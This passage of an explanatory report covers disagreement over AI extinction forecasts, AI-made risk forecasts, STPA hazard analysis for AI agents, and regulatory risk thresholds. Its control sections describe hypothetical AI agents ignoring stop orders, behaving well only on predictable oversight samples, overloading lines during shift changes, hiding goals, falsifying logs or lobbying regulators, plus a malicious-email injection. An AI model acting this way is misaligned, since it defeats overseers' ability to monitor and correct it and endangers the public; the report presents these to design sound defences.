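If the average were above 25%, the forecaster would already expect to be more worried later, and so should be more worried now. By the researchers' measure, a question like this is about 5–10% as informative as learning for certain whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. At least half the people in each group found a question that informative.

It was harder to find a question that would bring the two sides together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would move them. The concerned participants would be somewhat reassured if years went by without one. Yet the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap in a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant only from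 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. In early 2026, METR judged that AI agents inside companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but not a highly robust one, which doesn't clearly settle the question.

Most of the other good cruxes were informative for only one side. The concerned participants wanted to know about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to know about new lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking by real systems. The near-term economic effects of AI, though often discussed, would not have changed either group's views much.

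The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both put the chance that AI outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 at about 90%. They also gave similar chances that AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The sceptics put this at 30% and the concerned participants at 40%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned participants. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived.

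Waiting until 2030 won't settle a disagreement of four centuries, and the disagreement may not be entirely about evidence. For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Following trusted peers could be sensible, since they would probably have learned something new, but it could also be conformity.

### Whether the numbers should guide policy

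One sceptic commented that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". On that view, it might hardly matter to a government which group is right. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree, because they think the true risk could be far below even the sceptics' estimates and that nobody can tell whether it is.

In their view, a forecaster who wants to convince a doubter has to count similar past events, calculate from a theory, or ask the doubter to trust their judgement. Car insurers can count accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have observed, but no comparable theory covers technological progress or how governments will respond to it. Forecasters of AI extinction therefore have to rely on judgement, and in the 2022 tournament the extinction estimates of an AI expert at the 75th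 percentile and a superforecaster at the 25th differed by at least a factor of 100.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments basing policy on forecasts of extinction, partly on grounds of legitimacy. They argue that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, especially when the restrictions burden some people more than others. Their main example is limits on the open release of AI models. They don't object to forecasts of extinction as academic work or as advice to companies, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can help governments if the milestones are meaningful. The community on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought policymakers could learn very little from it, because the question defined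 parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting or AI safety. That is plausible, but their next argument is weaker. The logarithmic score infinitely penalizes a forecast of 0% for something that then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster will choose a number near the top of their range. But a forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, about 5%. That is also the right figure for a decision that has to allow for both possibilities.

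Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that people who refuse to give a number still rely on one. Narayanan and Kapoor call for policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Both statements depend on a view of how large the risk is and what affects it. People also interpret words like "negligible" very differently, so a view expressed in such words is hard to challenge.

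A budget decision can imply a probability of disaster even if no official has written one down. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion a year and would halve the yearly chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The rule pays for itself if the yearly chance without it is above 0.2%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as though the chance is lower.

One of Hickman's examples contains a mistake that readers can find only because she uses numbers. She imagines someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day. This person gives such an attack a 1% chance. These beliefs contradict each other, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already makes the overall risk at least one in 100,000, ten times the starting figure.

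She also argues that changes in a forecast can be more useful than its level. On Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, while published commentators disagreed widely. Russia invaded on 24 February. But evidence about extinction from AI is much harder to interpret than the troop build-up those forecasters could watch.

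A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a good policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that probabilities aren't the only way to express this uncertainty, and governments have methods for choosing between policies without them.

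The objection is strongest against a law justified only by a figure such as 10%. It resurfaced in September 2026 after Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher, published his estimate. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) called the estimate "a hunch with a percent sign". That phrase fairly describes where such a number comes from, and it applies equally to a confident 0%.

### Forecasts by AI models

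In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts made entirely by AI models. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes how it works. AIRO uses the four eligible models that score highest on an index of general capability, with at most one per model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The published figure is the median of the four forecasts. The system runs weekly, according to the institute's project page.

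AIRO uses the familiar threshold of the death of a tenth of humanity. The table compares AIRO's forecasts from 10 September with those of the institute's human expert panel from May and June.

| Deadline | AI catastrophe: AIRO | AI catastrophe: expert panel | Catastrophe from any cause: AIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% |
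| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% |

The models' risk forecasts are higher than the experts' at every date the two have in common. The yearly risk in the models' forecasts also grows quickly. A risk of 0.01% in the first year and a total of 0.47% by the end of 2030 implies an average of about 0.14% a year after the first, or 14 times as much. Forecasts also vary between models. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%.

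For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, asked many more models a simpler question. Kauk gave 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 AI researcher survey's question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Each model answered five times at each reasoning setting, without web access. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the 1,321 researchers.

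It would be a mistake to read this as 241 witnesses agreeing. The models learned from much the same text, which probably included the survey and its results, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among people. A standard formula shows how much such overlap matters. If n forecasters' errors have an average correlation of r, their average is only as reliable as that of

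n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about two. Even with a correlation of 0.1, it is fewer than ten.

Some of Kauk's results don't look like simple repetition. Expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at $0.03 per million input tokens (the units of text that users pay for) to 13.2% at $16. Models that reasoned longer gave about the same best guess but a higher top of the range. Newer models' estimates were closer together but no higher on average. Better models may assess the danger more accurately, or developers may just train them differently, and the study can't show which explanation is right.

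### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The main argument for taking AI forecasts seriously is that models have become very good at ordinary forecasting. Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of the ten best bots competes with ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished 20.03 points per question ahead in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 ahead in spring 2026 and 0.26 ahead that summer. The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually.

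The Forecasting Research Institute also found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its own benchmark, ForecastBench (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). However, it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison rests on an extrapolation. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that forecasters receive the market's current price with them. By August 2026, no system or group had reliably beaten that price. A model can do well on these questions by staying close to the market price, which is already a good estimate, but there is no trustworthy market price for a catastrophe in 2100.

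The Metaculus questions also differ greatly from questions about catastrophe. Typical examples, according to Metaculus, are how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026 and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Such questions are settled within months, and past figures and news reports are a good guide to the answers. Metaculus's prompt for its own bots says that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This assumption works well for questions that close within a few months, but the sceptics and the concerned group could not agree on it in 2023. A forecaster who does well by relying on it every quarter hasn't shown that it holds for the arrival of AGI.

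Good short-run scores show that a model can find relevant information, weigh it sensibly and avoid wild overconfidence, all of which a good long-run forecast requires. But a model could lower all its catastrophe estimates a hundredfold, or raise them tenfold, without noticeably changing its score in these tournaments. Forecasts about misaligned AI have a further problem, because a model that was hiding its goals might also misstate the risk they pose.

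Adding forecasters does not help if most of them are weak. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals and did much worse than the top ten bots alone.

### Uses for a cheap forecast

Researchers can ask AI models far more questions than any human panel would answer. AIRO's models, for instance, forecast how capable the best AI will be in six months and then estimate the risk again assuming different results. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high. This shows how strongly the models' risk estimates depend on the capability they assume, but, like the expert panel's conditional forecasts, it doesn't show that slowing AI down would reduce the risk by a similar amount. Researchers can repeat the exercise every week.

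Researchers can also use AI models to test their questions before putting them to a human panel. If a model's answer doubles when "AI-related" becomes "caused by AI", the wording probably needs work. A program can also check for contradictions, such as a higher probability of the same event by 2030 than by 2050. Researchers should ask each question more than once, because in Kauk's study only about half of the variation between single answers reflected stable differences between models and settings, and the rest was noise. Averaging five answers raised the stable share to about 85%.

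A weekly series is most useful for noticing change, provided the forecasters stay the same. AIRO replaces its models as better ones appear, which can move the median even when nothing in the world has changed. Suppose the four estimates for 2050 are 1.5%, 5.5%, 6.5% and 7.5%, which gives a median of 6%. If a new model that estimates 8% replaces the one that estimated 1.5%, the median rises to 7%. Running the old and new models side by side for a few weeks would separate the effect of replacing a model from the effect of changes in the world.

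AIRO's models also forecast smaller harms, including cyber incidents and cases of misaligned behaviour, over periods as short as six months. Researchers will be able to check many of those forecasts long before 2030, and could then see whether the models tend to overestimate or underestimate the harm AI does. These forecasts are much more relevant to catastrophic risk than forecasts of Tesla's deliveries.

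## From failure scenarios to design requirements and working practices

If an AI system might keep sending commands after its operators tell it to stop, an engineer can write a rule against that, build a switch that enforces the rule, and test the switch. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method that did best in McCormack's comparison, sets out the steps for turning a scenario into a testable rule. It comes from the work of Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and engineers use it in aviation, rail, car manufacturing and defence.

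STPA treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits. The analyst therefore examines whoever sets and enforces those limits, including managers and regulators, as well as the parts that might break.

### A power grid run by an AI agent

Suppose a regional electricity company lets an AI agent run its grid. The agent tells power stations to raise or lower their output, switches transmission lines in and out, and cuts off districts when demand exceeds supply. (To keep the example short, it leaves out the automatic cut-outs that protect lines on a real grid.)

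The analysts first identify the losses, the outcomes that nobody involved will accept. In this case, the losses are death or injury, the destruction of equipment, and the company's loss of control over its own grid. They then identify the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. One hazard is a line carrying more power than its limit. The line might survive this on a cool, windy day but not on a hot, still one.

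Reversing the hazard gives the first constraint, that no line may exceed its limit. If a line does exceed its limit, a second constraint requires someone to notice and relieve it within the ten minutes it takes to burn out in this example.

The analysts then draw who controls whom:

regulator → company management → control room → AI agent → grid

In the drawing, commands run from left to right and feedback from right to left. Sensors on the lines report to the agent, and the agent sends the control room a summary every five minutes. The drawing shows that the control room learns about the grid only from the agent it supervises, which is a weakness.

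In the third step, the analysts take each command in the drawing and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA gives them four possibilities to check. For the command "suspend the agent", they might write:

| How the command can be unsafe | In the example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The agent overloads a line and the control room lets it carry on |
| Giving it creates a hazard | The control room suspends the agent halfway through a switching sequence, and nobody is ready to take over |
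| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The control room suspends the agent after the line has burned out |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The control room gives the agent its authority back before anyone has found the fault |

The last step is to find causes. Take the suspension that comes too late. A sensor reading reaches the agent within one minute, and the next summary may be five minutes away. The operator needs three minutes to understand the problem and decide. Company policy requires the duty manager's approval, which takes six minutes, and it takes two more to suspend the agent and reroute the power by hand:

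1 + 5 + 3 + 6 + 2 = 17 minutes

The line burns out after ten minutes, although every person and device did what the company's procedures require. Dropping the manager's approval cuts the total time to 11 minutes, and sending the readings straight to the control room cuts it to 12. Neither change is enough alone, but together they cut the total to six minutes.

The analysts can now write requirements, each with a test:

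| Who must act | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| System designers | Line readings reach the control room within one minute, through a connection the agent cannot alter | Engineers simulate an overload while the agent's summary shows normal values, and time the alarm |
| The company | The operator on duty may suspend the agent without approval, and every shift includes someone trained to run the grid by hand | In unannounced drills, staff relieve the line within five minutes of the alarm |
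| The regulator | Inspectors hold two drills a year and withdraw the agent's authority after a failed one | An outside auditor compares the drill records with the licensing decisions |

The direct connection would also help if the agent hid an overload, for the same reason that MILTON's government would need crash figures from hospitals. Because the company's requirement lets an operator suspend the agent without anyone's approval, operators will sometimes do so without good reason, and the company has to pay for staff who can take over safely.

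Software can enforce some constraints directly. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using STPA to find an agent's hazards and then applying information-flow control, a computer security technique. Agents often add each tool's output to the model's input, so one malicious e-mail could influence everything the model does afterwards. A rule for the grid agent might block any switching command that depends on text from outside the company. This rule would hold whatever the model concluded, whereas a filter for suspicious commands would miss some.

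*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a similar adaptation of STPA that also restricts the order in which an agent uses its tools. The grid agent might have to run a load calculation before switching a line. The survey lists as unsolved the question of how developers should establish, approve and revise such requirements so that they cover everyone affected. In the grid example, the analysts' list of losses omits households that can't afford a backup generator. If those households had a say, they might add a limit on how often the agent may cut off the same district.

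### Where control can fail

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* supplies prompts for the last step of the method. It examines a simple arrangement in which people oversee a system that contains an AI, and identifies how the AI could cause each part to fail. The right-hand column below applies its findings to the grid.

| Part of the arrangement | Causes the study identifies | On the grid |
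|---|---|---|
| The overseers' rules | Rules are missing, out of date, too slow or relaxed too soon, or people depend on the AI too much to enforce them | Managers won't suspend the agent because they have dismissed the staff who could replace it |
| The overseers' understanding | They misjudge the AI's abilities or goals, or it behaves well only in tests | After an update, the agent reroutes power in ways the operators can't follow |
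| The AI and its surroundings | The AI ignores commands that conflict with its goals, or that it judges to be mistaken | The agent keeps a large customer connected because its training rewarded revenue |
| Commands and feedback | They are late, missing or false, or the AI exploits the check on who is giving orders | The agent treats a genuine stop order as coming from an impostor |

The study works through one case, in which an imaginary intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots. Human overseers check samples of the flagged and unflagged chats. In one scenario, the agent finds better signs of a plot than the keywords its overseers chose, and stops flagging some of the keywords. The overseers notice, order it to go back to the keywords, and unknowingly make an attack more likely. A search for misbehaving AI could easily miss this possibility, because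 the agent is right and the overseers' correction causes the harm.

In another scenario, the agent can predict which chats the overseers will sample and behaves well only on those. If the overseers check a random 2% of unflagged chats and the agent has passed over 100 threatening ones, the chance that at least one of them turns up is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

If the agent knows the sample in advance, the chance falls to zero. One requirement is therefore to choose the sample after the agent has made its decisions, using random numbers it can't see.

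The researchers found their prompts straightforward to use, but they wrote both the prompts and the case. The study also covers only systems already in operation and leaves out groups of AI agents, AI that improves itself, and the management and regulation above the human overseers.

A researcher who modelled loss of control at the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024 starts from those higher levels. The researcher's essay *Engineering a Safer World*, named after Leveson's book, describes using one of Leveson's general diagrams of development and operations as a starting point for some of the institute's work. Every overseer, from a control room to a parliament, has to observe, understand, decide and act, and an analyst can ask how each step could fail. A company may rely on falsified logs. A regulator may lack the staff to make sense of what it sees, or lobbyists may sway its decisions.

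The essay argues that AI differs from other hazardous technology because it could interfere with oversight at every level, for example by tampering with a company's records, lobbying its regulator or spreading propaganda among voters. Automating research could weaken oversight even without interference, since a laboratory with fewer people has fewer potential whistleblowers. The researcher therefore sees loss of control as a series of breaches, each making the next easier. The essay explains this way of thinking but doesn't report what the institute's models found, so it can't show whether the models predict real failures.

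### An AI that works against its controls

Safety engineers usually assume that the system they control isn't trying to defeat them. The plan for Google DeepMind in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) makes a central distinction between harm an AI causes by mistake and harm it causes knowingly. If an agent running a power grid burns out a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance, that is a mistake, and Shah and colleagues expect testing and other standard practices to make such mistakes much rarer. If an AI knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend, they treat it as an adversary and borrow from computer security, where defenders plan for an employee who might betray them.

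The grid requirements show why the distinction matters. Allowing one minute for the reading, three for the decision and two for each line, a single operator can relieve n overloaded lines in

4 + 2n minutes

The third line gets relief just as the ten minutes run out, and the fourth gets it two minutes too late. An agent that makes occasional mistakes will rarely overload four lines at once, but one trying to cause a blackout would, perhaps during a change of shift. The company could pass every drill with a single overloaded line and still be unable to handle four at once.

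Supporters of STPA can answer that the method already asks analysts to assume the worst conditions, and that these can include the agent's own choices. An analyst who includes them will add a device, outside the agent's reach, that limits the agent to switching two lines in any ten minutes. The chat-monitoring case includes deception in this way. STPA's users also have experience with people, who can lie and scheme too. The study on loss of control points out that the method has been useful for organisations in which one chief executive directs thousands of employees who together are far more capable than the executive.

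That comparison is only partly reassuring, because employees have different interests and some report wrongdoing, while a thousand copies of one model might all stay silent. The study notes that AI may differ from people in speed and in the scale at which it can deceive. It leaves open whether the approach works for AGI, but suggests that finding no workable controls would still be useful as a reason not to build the system.

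The objection is stronger against the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which studies how small, ordinary variations in work combine to cause an accident. FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses FRAM alongside STPA and acknowledges that an agent adapting its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate that assumption.

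STPA can thus include a hostile AI, but it can't show that the analysts have thought of everything such an AI might try. So a company also needs people who attack its controls as an adversary would.

### Review, reporting, stopping and staffing

Carlucci and colleagues studied an AI coding agent inside an imaginary AI company based on the published rules and reports of real ones. One hazard they identified is that the safeguards no longer match the abilities of the model in use. The resulting constraint requires the company to detect any mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. As on the grid, a stop order could come too late because approval is slow or a warning is waiting in a queue. OpenAI has reported that its monitor reviews nearly all internal coding work by agents, with a delay of about 30 minutes. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take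 180 actions in that time.

The published documents cover access limits and monitoring in much more detail than who is in charge. They mention an authority to pause or restrict a model without naming who holds it, and they name no owner for incident reporting. One official can allow a model's temporary use before a full audit, but the documents name nobody who can cut that use back. Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have assigned these jobs internally. Still, outsiders can't check a power when they don't know who holds it, and an employee may not know whom to call in an emergency.

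A company could fix this by naming a person and a deputy for every shift and protecting both from punishment if a stop turns out to be unnecessary. It would also have to practise working without the AI. Otherwise managers may refuse to stop a system even when they recognise that they should, because too much depends on it.

A human reviewer usually receives an agent's code together with the agent's explanation of it. This can make the review less independent, because someone who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code fits it. A simple remedy would be for the reviewer to write down what the code does before seeing the explanation. Independence can also suffer because agents write tests and documentation that reviewers later use to judge what is normal, so an agent's bad habits can gradually become part of the standard.

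Staffing matters because AI can produce work faster than people can check it. Suppose five reviewers have a combined 2,000 minutes a day to check 200 changes, or ten minutes per change. If AI agents triple the number of changes, that falls to three minutes and twenty seconds. The company then has to hire more reviewers, limit the number of changes or accept weaker checks, and it should make that choice openly instead of letting review time fall by default.

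Controls can also weaken together when managers respond to pressure to work faster. After months without an incident, they grant exceptions to access rules, delete alarms that have never caught anything and leave the number of reviewers unchanged, and each decision looks sensible by itself. A new model can also create an immediate gap in monitoring that was set up for its predecessor. Companies can guard against these problems by repeating their tests after every change of model and tracking a few figures, such as the time from alarm to intervention, the number and age of access exceptions, and the volume of AI-written changes per reviewer. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that companies publish summaries of such figures but give the details only to an auditor, because the details could help an attacker.

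The team identified these dangers from public documents and reasoning, with some help from language models in suggesting scenarios. Nobody has yet used a company's own data to confirm that they occur, so the team chose not to rank them.

### Techniques borrowed from other industries

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), Koessler and Schuett reviewed ten techniques from fields such as finance, aviation and nuclear power. They strongly recommended risk classifications, the Delphi method and risk matrices, which are tables that rank risks by likelihood and consequence. They recommended, less strongly, scenario analysis, maps of causes, bowtie diagrams and the fishbone method, in which analysts work back from a risk by repeatedly asking why it might occur. They were less enthusiastic about STPA, checklists and cross-impact analysis, which asks experts how each event would change the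 odds of the others.

They cautioned that STPA takes a long time to learn and use, and advised companies to begin with bowties and save STPA for complicated problems. They also noted a dispute over whether STPA finds more causes of accidents than older methods or merely different ones.

Researchers have since applied several of these techniques to advanced AI. Saeri and colleagues ran a large Delphi study, the 2026 estimate of loss of control used a bowtie, and at least three teams have tried STPA. There is much less evidence that the companies have adopted them. OpenAI consulted professional forecasters before it released GPT-4, and they predicted that a delay would ease competition. But *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that companies' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts without describing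 any systematic way of finding hazards. Without a systematic method, it is hard to tell whether a company has overlooked a hazard.

Cost may be less of an obstacle than companies fear. Mylius describes a trial at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects that, if caught earlier, would probably not have gone on to cause at least four major incidents. The result is encouraging, but the number of preventable incidents was estimated in hindsight, the trial concerned ordinary software, and one of the two people who reported it also co-wrote the STPA handbook. Mylius proposes that AI companies run their own small trials, recording the cost and counting the serious scenarios that their existing methods missed.

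### Expected and demonstrated effects

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) provide the most detailed ratings of individual measures. They asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The table gives the lowest and highest agreement across the four risks for some of the measures.

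| Measure | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Third-party audit of the model before release | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of the company's testing | 63–83% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Board risk committees, internal audit and similar bodies | 59–79% |
| Safety drills | 34–64% |

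Incident reporting came first for three of the four risks, but the order near the top matters little. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for example, 69 people backed incident reporting, 66 backed third-party audits and 65 backed risk assessments. For disruption of critical sectors, the category closest to the grid example, training models to be harmless came joint last with 37%. These experts had more confidence in outside scrutiny than in such training.

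The ratings have important limits as a guide to preventing catastrophe. The four risks did not include loss of control. Only six of the 76 experts worked in industry, and all 76 had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators supervised it. Agreement that a measure works also doesn't show how large its effect is, since everyone could agree while expecting it to cut the risk by a twentieth. Participants in the later Delphi study did estimate effect sizes, but only for an unspecified package of measures.

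Uuk and colleagues themselves call for evidence of what the measures achieve in practice, but the companies' reports contain little. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI's monitoring produced about 1,000 moderately serious alerts in five months. That count shows that the monitoring catches some problems, but not what share it misses. Anthropic has described how it investigates incidents, but said it had not evaluated how well those investigations catch a misaligned model.

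A company can measure what share of violations its staff miss by planting some and counting how many they find. Showing that the failure rate is low takes many tests. If the grid company's staff pass 50 drills in a row, their true failure rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 1%, they would have to pass about 300 in a row, and the agent would have to be unable to tell a drill from an emergency.

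## Deciding how much risk is tolerable

Even if enough drills convinced an inspector that the grid company's staff fail no more than 1% of the time, the inspector would still have to decide whether 1% is good enough. That depends on how much damage a blackout would do, what better training would cost and how much danger people will accept, so more drills can't settle it. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, argues that analysts should estimate a risk without regard to the decision-maker's preferences, and that the decision-maker should then combine the estimate with their own attitude to risk. Two ministers who agree that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% can therefore disagree about what to do without either being mistaken.

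### Limits in other industries

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, 100 reactors would have one such accident a century on average. The benchmark is a proxy for harm to the public, since a damaged core need not hurt anyone outside the plant. The NRC (1997) treats it as subsidiary to its health objectives, which limit the risk to people living nearby. The NRC intended its safety goals to guide regulation in general, not to decide individual licences, but by 1997 its staff had drafted guidelines that applied the benchmark to particular plants.

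In aviation, the limit on how often a failure may happen depends on how bad it is. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a failure that could seriously injure or kill a few people on an airliner should happen no more than about once in ten million flight hours. A catastrophic failure, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, should happen no more than about once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely, and generally considers a calculation alone insufficient because the inputs are so uncertain.

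A risk limit also needs a defined scope. The aviation figure applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately. If a fleet flew ten million hours a year and had 100 such possible failures, each exactly at the limit, it would lose one aircraft a year on average. Similarly, a limit of 0.1% a year for each AI model would allow a total risk of about 5% a year if 50 models were at the limit and their risks were independent.

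Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses two limits to judge risk. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and one below the lower limit is broadly acceptable. If a risk falls between them, the operator must reduce it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a standard called "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces the two limits to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations.

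Suppose 1,000 people live near a chemical plant, and each has a one-in-20,000 chance of dying in an accident there in any year. That makes 0.05 expected deaths a year, and a new barrier would halve it. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* put the value of preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001, so the barrier is worth £25,000 a year. If it costs £30,000 a year, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the ALARP rule would probably still require it. If it costs £2 million a year, the company could refuse to install it because the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Critics complain that this phrase is vague and that the rule encourages excessive caution.

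The table gives examples of these two-part limits. The figures for individuals come from the consultancy Risktec, which describes them as generally accepted for hazardous industries. The others come from a survey cited in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024).

| Risk, per year | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a particular worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
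| Death of a particular member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Accident killing 1,000 people, transport of dangerous substances, UK | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Accident killing 1,000 people, fixed installations and tunnels, Switzerland | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion |

Regulators largely agree on how much risk to an individual is tolerable, partly because they copy each other, but the British and Swiss limits for large accidents differ by a factor of 100,000. AI regulators therefore have no standard limit for large accidents to adopt.

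Existing risk limits also cannot extend to the scale of a global catastrophe. Dutch nuclear rules lower the acceptable probability a hundredfold each time the number of deaths rises tenfold, from one in 100,000 a year for ten deaths to one in a billion for 1,000. For 820 million deaths, the same formula gives about 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ a year. Nobody could show that a technology met such a limit, so applying it would amount to a ban.

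### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

In 2024, Koessler and her colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed that AI companies and regulators set risk thresholds, which limit the probability of a harm of a given size, in addition to the capability thresholds companies already relied on. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model requires specified safeguards.

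| | Risk threshold | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A model may add at most 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of a $10 billion cyberattack | A model can break into a realistic practice network without help |
| How to check it | Model the routes to harm and estimate their probabilities | Test the model |
| Main strength | Limits the harm itself | Gives much less uncertain results |
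| Main weakness | Rests on unreliable estimates | Leaves out attackers, defences and everything else that affects harm |

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to decide where the capability thresholds should go. An invented example shows the steps. A regulator first adopts the 0.1-point limit in the table. Analysts then estimate that 50 criminal groups might attempt such an attack, each with a 0.01% chance of success in a year, which gives a total risk of about 0.5% without AI. They expect a model that can do parts of the attack to raise each group's chance to 0.011%. This adds 0.05 points, which is within the limit. A model that can carry out the whole attack on a practice network would raise each group's chance to 0.03%:

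50 × (0.03% − 0.01%) = 1 percentage point

Because that is ten times the limit, the regulator makes success on the practice network the capability threshold and requires any model that reaches it to have safeguards that remove at least 90% of the added risk. Testers then only have to check what the model can do and how well the safeguards work.

The uncertainty remains, but it now affects the choice of threshold. If there are 500 groups rather than 50, the weaker model already adds half a point but will still pass its test. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform thresholds and decisions, but not determine them until the estimates are more reliable.

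Safety regulators have used measurable stand-ins for risk before. HSE limits the concentration of hazardous substances in workplace air because an inspector can measure a concentration but not a worker's chance of developing cancer. For many substances, toxicologists have data on how much harm a given dose does, but AI researchers have no comparable data linking test scores to harm.

Stating the acceptable risk openly and in advance also prevents a company from seeing an estimate first and then deciding that the result is tolerable. Using a common unit, such as expected deaths, helps it avoid accidentally being strict about cyberattacks and lax about biological weapons. But a company that knows the limit has a reason to produce an estimate just below it. Koessler and colleagues suggest having each assessor estimate only one step of the route to harm, so that nobody can easily steer the overall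 estimate, and letting regulators check the result or make their own estimates.

Later work keeps the same basic structure. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that developers turn a tolerated level of risk into measurable targets for both signs of danger and how well the safeguards must work. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that capability tests don't necessarily replace risk estimates, though it acknowledges that estimates for rare events involve debatable assumptions. Companies have been slow to put these ideas into practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the company ruled out "severe harm" without defining it.

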